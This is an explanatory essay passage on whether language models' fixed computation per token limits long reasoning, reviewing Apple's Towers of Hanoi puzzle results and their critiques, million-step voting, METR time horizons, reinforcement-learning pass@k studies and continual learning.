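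If the first explanation is correct, it weakens the objection about training data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, and nobody has to write out the corrections. But the experiment only covers mistakes in earlier answers, not mistakes inside a single long chain of thought.

The team also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could manage more than six words without writing intermediate steps, but the limits were much higher with a chain of thought.

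| Reasoning model | Words added up correctly in one reply |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps under LeCun's formula. But Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory add up the list in parallel, so the task requires little serial depth. The task measures accuracy over many small operations, and one in which each step depends on the previous result might be harder.

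### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that long chains of thought break down comes from a group at Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two were the Towers of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to switch sides by sliding or jumping over one another. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

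The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. In the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight discs, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves.

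The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, mostly well below their length limit. On the hardest puzzles, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its reasoning on it. These results count against the claim that a reasoning model spends more steps on a harder problem. The architecture allowed these models to continue, but they had not been trained to do so when it would have been useful.

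Shojaee and colleagues then included a solution algorithm in the prompts for the Towers of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Since finding a method should take more work than following one, they concluded that the models struggled to carry out logical steps, not only to discover a solution.

That conclusion is doubtful for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in the prompt was a search that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have had to search. The Hanoi algorithm is a better test, because it determines every move. To move a stack of discs, it first moves all but the largest to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way, so the model has to keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once.

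### Which objections hold up?

Some of the larger puzzles were unfair because they had no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, as it did in Apple's test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that, with a boat for k people, the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Apple's group later dropped the cases with six or more pairs, but this does not affect the failures with three pairs.

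Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the answer takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the limit. Apple's group removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models ended their answers early. One model had written that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. But early stopping cannot explain the illegal moves. With ten discs, the first mistake typically came within the first hundred or so of 1,023 moves.

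Randomness in choosing tokens is not the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 failed on eight-disc puzzles when it always picked the most probable token, but solved about 18 per cent of them with random sampling.

Claude's error rate per move apparently rises with the size of the puzzle. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggest that the collapse may only reflect small errors adding up. A model that gets 99.99 per cent of its moves right would have a 44 per cent chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 discs. However, a constant error rate does not fit the failures on smaller puzzles. With eight discs, Claude typically made its first mistake around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2 per cent. At that rate, it should have solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but it succeeded nearly every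 time.

Other critics changed the task. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for the result to be reliable. This shows the models could produce the method. Apple's group replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's ability to reason through the steps.

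Khan and colleagues gave models access to Python. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs, and sometimes declared it impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. It simulated its first plan, found a mistake and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o, also with Python, ran a faulty plan and did not detect the error. So a tool can keep track of the steps, but the model still has to detect when the result is wrong.

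This difference persists in later models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both failed on the deep circuits, but their success rate per step stayed much steadier when they could write and run code.

Part of Apple's finding still holds: reasoning models from early 2025 often could not carry out a few hundred simple moves correctly, even with a known method and enough room to write them out. That supports the practical version of the fixed-time argument for those models. It is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people, because Apple did not test people under the same conditions. A person who had to write down 255 moves without a board or any mistakes might well fail too.

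### A million moves without a mistake

Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

A program made a new call to the model for each move, so no model wrote a million-step chain of thought. Each call supplied the current position of the discs, the previous move and a simple rule. The rule was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. Turing's human computer could resume work from a written note in much the same way.

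This rule is easier to follow than Apple's because the next move depends only on the position and the previous move. The model did not have to remember unfinished subtasks or search a long list of moves. Its error rate hardly changed as the number of discs grew, whereas Apple's results imply a rising rate. Individual moves are no harder with more discs, so this suggests that the earlier models struggled largely with keeping track of a long computation.

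Even so, a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would have a chance of about 1 in 10^456 of making a million correct moves in a row. The program therefore asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree with one another. If the calls are independent, the right answer wins with probability

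p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, with a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins at about one step in a billion, so the chance of any wrong step in a million is about 0.1 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, the same lead would give the whole run only a one in three chance of success, but a lead of four would raise it to about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

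Voting helps only if the calls do not all make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 positions in a trial and found none where it failed both times. During the full run, however, some positions caused repeated mistakes, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Although each step was simple, answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, because a model that had misread the position often argued in circles.

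The method also needs small steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and matching votes would take a very long time to appear. *LEAD* (2026) examined the same question with the Towers of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and found that separating the steps improved reliability more than shortening the text the model had to read.

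The surrounding program was therefore mostly responsible for the million moves. It divided the task, supplied the rule, carried the position from call to call, and discarded suspicious answers. The model read a position and applied a two-part rule, which a few lines of ordinary code could also have done. But the program did not choose any moves and could not determine which ones were right. A system can thus get a very long and exact result from a component that makes mistakes, much as computers use error correction to cope with faulty bits. However, the experiment does not show that a language model can keep a train of thought going for a million steps.

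Meyerson and colleagues chose the strategy and the steps in advance, so they say they measured execution, not insight. For many problems, finding the right steps is the hard part. In a small preliminary experiment, the models instead proposed how to break a multiplication into steps, then voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95 per cent accuracy, though these are short calculations.

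### How long can models work in 2026?

In most work, unlike in a list of Hanoi moves, people can correct their mistakes. If a program crashes, the programmer can read the error message and fix the bug. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, mainly in software. It times skilled people on each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon, is the time that people need rather than the time that the model runs.

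The first three values in the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last value comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
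| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit.

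A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. If LeCun's formula applied to these tasks, with a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. The growth in horizons does not refute the formula, because a falling error rate would produce the same growth. But it is strong evidence against LeCun's practical conclusion, because the horizon of the best models grew more than two-hundredfold in three years.

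A model's success on long tasks depends partly on its harness, the program that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages its text. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. A long game can produce more text than the context window holds, so something has to decide what to keep. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published in September, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

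We can't tell from the comparison how much each feature contributed, and only the lower score is suitable for comparing Astra with other models. But a limit on computation per token cannot explain the difference, because both tests used the same model. The model did far better when the surrounding software handled its text in a way that suited it. This help was also more general than the help in the Hanoi experiment, since a context manager works without the solution to a particular game.

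*ExeWorldBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as it did on short sequences. When the same model ran inside Codex CLI, its score fell less than any other system's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists two open questions, which are how to divide the credit between model and harness and whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

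The best systems still fail at long tasks fairly often. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave frontier models, including Astra, up to three hours for each of a set of difficult command-line tasks. Many models made substantial progress on tasks they did not finish. In runs of at least 40 steps, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands in the first 40 steps repeated an earlier command, compared with 28 per cent of Astra's. Some repetition is useful, such as rerunning tests after each change, but Astra spent more of its steps writing and editing files.

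## Is a long chain of thought an open-ended exploration?

The first premise of the fixed-time argument is about the ability to keep exploring a problem, which means raising alternatives, abandoning the ones that fail and, in hard cases, forming an idea that was not available at the start. A model can work for a long time without doing any of this. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment, a rule in the prompt determined every move, so the model had no alternatives to consider.

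A small puzzle shows the difference. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each of them once. An invented chain of thought might run like this:

> 8 × 3 is 24, but that leaves an 8 and a 3, and I can't make 1 or 0 from those. Adding all four gives 22. 8 × 8 is 64, and taking away 3 × 3 leaves 55. So far I have only used whole numbers. What about 8 ÷ 3? Then 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and 8 ÷ 1/3 is 24.

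The model tries three combinations and drops each one when it fails. It then identifies what they had in common, which leads it to fractions. The failed attempts are useful because the model can use them in later passes. A chain of thought that adds up 2,000 numbers is much longer but involves no such choices. A model can also write "alternatively" many times without making progress, so neither length nor vocabulary is a good measure of exploration.

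The architecture allows this kind of search, since each new line can depend on what has failed so far. How well a model searches depends on its training.

### Does reinforcement learning help models find new solutions?

In the usual training of a reasoning model, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average. If one answer in four is right, it ends up with 0.75 and the others with −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write text like the right answer. If all four are wrong, they all end up with zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model learns nothing from such a group, although these are the problems for which it most needs a new idea.

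Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. They compared reasoning models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

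pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for many. Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell steadily.

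With that many attempts, a model might guess the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. A lucky guess is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

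*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. After brief training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 problems that it had previously got wrong. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

These results suggest that short reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. That is still a considerable gain, because a user who gets one good answer doesn't have to pick it out from 256 different ones. Pass@k measures success across separate attempts, but a reasoning model may try several approaches within a single chain of thought, so a lower pass@256 doesn't show that the model explores less in each attempt.

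Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger model. The distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Both have the same architecture, so the narrowing in the other models comes from their training, not from a limit on computation per token.

### What happens with longer or different training?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is close to 100 per cent. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. In one run, training from the fifth pass through the problems to the twentieth raised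 pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The researchers then trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Because the model had no successes to imitate, this training could only steer it away from what it had already tried.

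Training for longer may also help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which the model concentrates on answers that already work and a later one in which it starts to produce less likely answers. But longer training is not enough if the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model could never solve. All four failed, although two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a version that the base model could solve about 20 per cent of the time.

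One way around this is to give credit for partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to solve families of programming problems that they had failed in every earlier attempt. At first they received credit for each test their programs passed. Once they were passing all the tests in a few cases, under 1 per cent, the researchers rewarded only complete solutions. After a period with little progress, the models suddenly found the key strategy, and their success rate rose from zero to nearly 100 per cent.

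Another way is to show the model a few solutions. Cai and colleagues gave models 20 worked solutions to problems near or beyond the edge of their ability, then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from a teacher, so this is weaker evidence of exploration than the programming result.

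These experiments contradict the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also show how much this training depends on early successes, partial credit or outside help, all of which may be unavailable for an unsolved problem.

### Can a model learn when to change its approach?

Giving up on a failed approach is a skill in itself. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied it in a game where the best time to switch is known exactly. The player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. In most games the key works four times in five. In 5 per cent of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. After one failure with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

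0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21 per cent

After a second failure it is 57 per cent, and switching becomes the better choice.

The team trained small transformers on records of millions of such games. At first the models switched about as often as the probabilities would suggest, 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10 and 77 per cent, both closer to the best policy. So it did not simply make the models more likely to keep trying the key, even though the key usually works.

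The result was different when the original games rarely showed a player switching in time. When players switched in only one of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of the runs learned to switch, and training made switching even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The best predictor of whether a run would learn to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. At about 35 such groups, half of the runs learned it. A run that learned to switch usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle, including some on which it had hardly ever tried the alternative.

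Models can also switch approaches too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often abandoned a promising approach before working it out, a fault the paper calls underthinking. The models changed direction more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and many of the wrong answers contained the start of a correct solution. The researchers improved accuracy without further training by making words that signal a change of direction less likely for a while after each change. The models could therefore already complete some of the solutions they had abandoned.

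### Are the intermediate tokens thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to the natural reading of a line like "So far I have only used whole numbers" as a report of what the model is thinking. They prefer to call such text a "derivational trace". They point out that the marker between the trace and the answer has no special effect on how the network runs. In training like DeepSeek-R1's, the reward also depends on the final answer, regardless of what the trace contains, so a model can be rewarded for a nonsensical trace followed by the right answer.

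They describe the training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". A checking program identifies which of the model's answers are right, and training makes those answers easier for the model to produce. On this view, most of the testing happens during training, and the finished model is a better guesser. They accept that nobody yet knows whether such models go beyond approximate retrieval.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) tested how the steps a model writes before its answer relate to the answer itself. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes. In the training text, each solution followed a record of the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models wrote. The trained models often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. The team then trained other models on text that paired each maze with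 the record from a different one. These models did about as well as the first ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

This is good evidence that a convincing trace need not describe how a model reached its answer, but weaker evidence that the content of a trace never matters. Extra tokens give a model more parallel computation even when they are meaningless, such as rows of dots, and that may have been enough for these mazes. The content does matter in other tasks. For example, a model that tracks five cups by writing down their order will go wrong if someone replaces that order with a different one.

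Kambhampati and colleagues' remark about the marker also applies to paper. Nothing in a sheet of paper distinguishes rough work from an answer, and the rough work is useful because of what the person does after reading it. Whether later passes use the earlier text matters for the fixed-time argument, and they can use it even if it poorly describes what happens inside the network.

### How do models do on unsolved problems?

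Open problems are a harder test of exploration, because no solution exists for the model to retrieve. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran its FrontierMath Erdős test on problems of the kind that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each.

A success rate of 3 per cent is low, but mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so we can infer little from the result about whether a person would do better with the same budget. The two solutions show that a system built on a language model can find something new. The 66 failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have run out of money or time or searched badly, or the problems may require mathematics nobody has yet developed.

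In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The number of manuscripts can't be compared with 2 out of 68, because a count of finished results is not a success rate.

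Some systems leave most of the exploring to an outer program. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, language models suggest changes to code and an automatic test scores each new version. The outer program stores the best versions and selects which ones to develop further, so no single chain of thought has to contain the whole search. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. But this approach needs a score that detects small improvements, and some work, such as an incomplete proof, is difficult to score.

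In a discussion of *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, one participant suggested that a chain of thought is probably sufficient if the model has had enough training to use it well. Another replied that each deep problem has its own exponentially large space of possibilities, and that progress on one does not necessarily help with another. On this view, every new problem would require the kind of exploration that the Go program AlphaGo Zero did in training by playing against itself, and a chain of thought does very little of it.

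If most of the 722 results hold up, they count against the strong form of this view, since a single model would have made progress on many different problems. They do not show that the search took little computation. The participant who defended the view also granted that almost any architecture would be sufficient at a large enough scale, so the disagreement is largely about how much computation is needed.

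### Does a general intelligence choose its own problems?

In all these tests, people chose the problems. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this leaves out the most important part of intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he sees human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning prompts into output. He compares it with science, which he thinks begins when someone sees a problem, guesses at explanations, and then criticises and tests them. He says we know that people are general intelligences because we can tell the story of what they chose to care about.

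Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a test to Deutsch in which a future GPT-8 would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that passing would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

The objection that a model doesn't choose its own problems has little to do with a limit on computation per token. A model could list ten open questions in a chain of thought, compare them and pick one. It would be hard to tell whether the choice was the model's own or an imitation of how scientists explain theirs, but the same doubt would apply to a system with unlimited computation per token. People also do much intelligent work on problems that a teacher or employer gave them, so choosing one's own problems may be a sign of general intelligence without being necessary for every use of it.

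### Can a model keep learning if its weights stay fixed?

As a language model works on a problem, its text grows but the network processing it stays the same, whereas a person who spends a year on a problem thinks differently by the end. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model normally has no memory of it in the next.

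This leads to a better argument than the original one about fixed time, because it accounts for the chain of thought. Wyeth suspected in 2025 that language models cannot learn efficiently from their context or continually between conversations, and that both failures occur because the models cannot restructure what they know. He did not expect a scratchpad to fix this, since it is hard in practice to put a rich thought into a series of symbols without losing what matters.

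Wyeth's main evidence was that language models had never done anything important, such as proving a theorem that anyone cared about. A commenter objected that hardly any people have either. Wyeth answered that the models' failure was more surprising because they know far more than any person. He also said that a correct and reasonably interesting paper written mainly by a model would completely change his mind. The formally checked manuscripts of 2026 meet that condition or come close. However, a model can find a new proof without learning anything that lasts beyond the conversation, so these manuscripts do not settle the question of continual learning.

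In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) gives a more detailed version. He says he is not arguing that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. His central examples of learning are AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go over millions of games, and a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35. Both change permanently as they learn, and later learning builds on earlier learning. He argues that no set of notes could replace the 15-year-old's next 20 years of learning.

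In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. He thinks understanding concepts that build on one another takes more sequential steps than the layers can perform in one pass. The model can write notes, but every later pass uses the same weights, and in his view the model would understand the notes no better than the textbooks.

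Byrnes accepts that a model can in principle carry out any computation in its context window by imitating a Turing machine, but he claims that this would not amount to understanding, which has to be in the weights. A model could replace each new term with its definition until only familiar words were left, but the text would soon become very long. If every concept is defined by three simpler ones, a concept ten levels up expands into 3^10, or 59,049, basic terms. Someone who has learned the concepts in between doesn't have to expand them.

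### Notes, context and further training

One commenter replied that the model could write notes for its own use. A good explanation of matrices might be simple enough for the first few layers to process, leaving the rest free for eigenvectors. The stored keys and values for that explanation would then work much like updated weights. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such explanations, and to try another when one fails. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that it might be extremely inefficient, but added that human progress in linear algebra was inefficient too.

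Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it probably underestimates how much a model can bring from related fields. A model that has learned about lists of numbers, simultaneous equations and rotations would have something to build on, as a student would.

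A database solves the smaller problem of storing and retrieving facts. A model that records a user's favourite colour can look it up months later, and Byrnes doesn't dispute that this is useful. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up any fact about pulsed lasers but would not understand it. Another commenter objected that textbooks also contain connected explanations, so written knowledge is more useful than the example suggests. The objection is fair, but the man would still need years of study, and his brain would change as he learned.

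How much lasting learning a job requires is a separate question. Someone asked whether the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out the eight-hour programming tasks that models now complete. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. This may be true, but it also suggests that a model can do a lot of skilled work before the lack of lasting learning stops it.

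The most direct response is to change the model's weights. A developer could let a model work on a subject, turn the results into training text, train the model on that text, and repeat. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, a commenter suggested that a model might set up reinforcement learning for itself on a particular problem, as a substitute for learning while it works. The company Sakana AI has tried a faster method, in which a second network takes a document as input and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's weights.

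Repeated training is expensive and can make a model forget things it knew. Byrnes doesn't think methods like Sakana's amount to real continual learning, because he is looking for a system that can build entirely new fields of knowledge. But he expects somebody to invent such a system eventually, using a program that updates weights. A transformer's weights stay fixed during use because its operators keep them fixed. The operators could update the weights between tasks without giving the model more computation per token.
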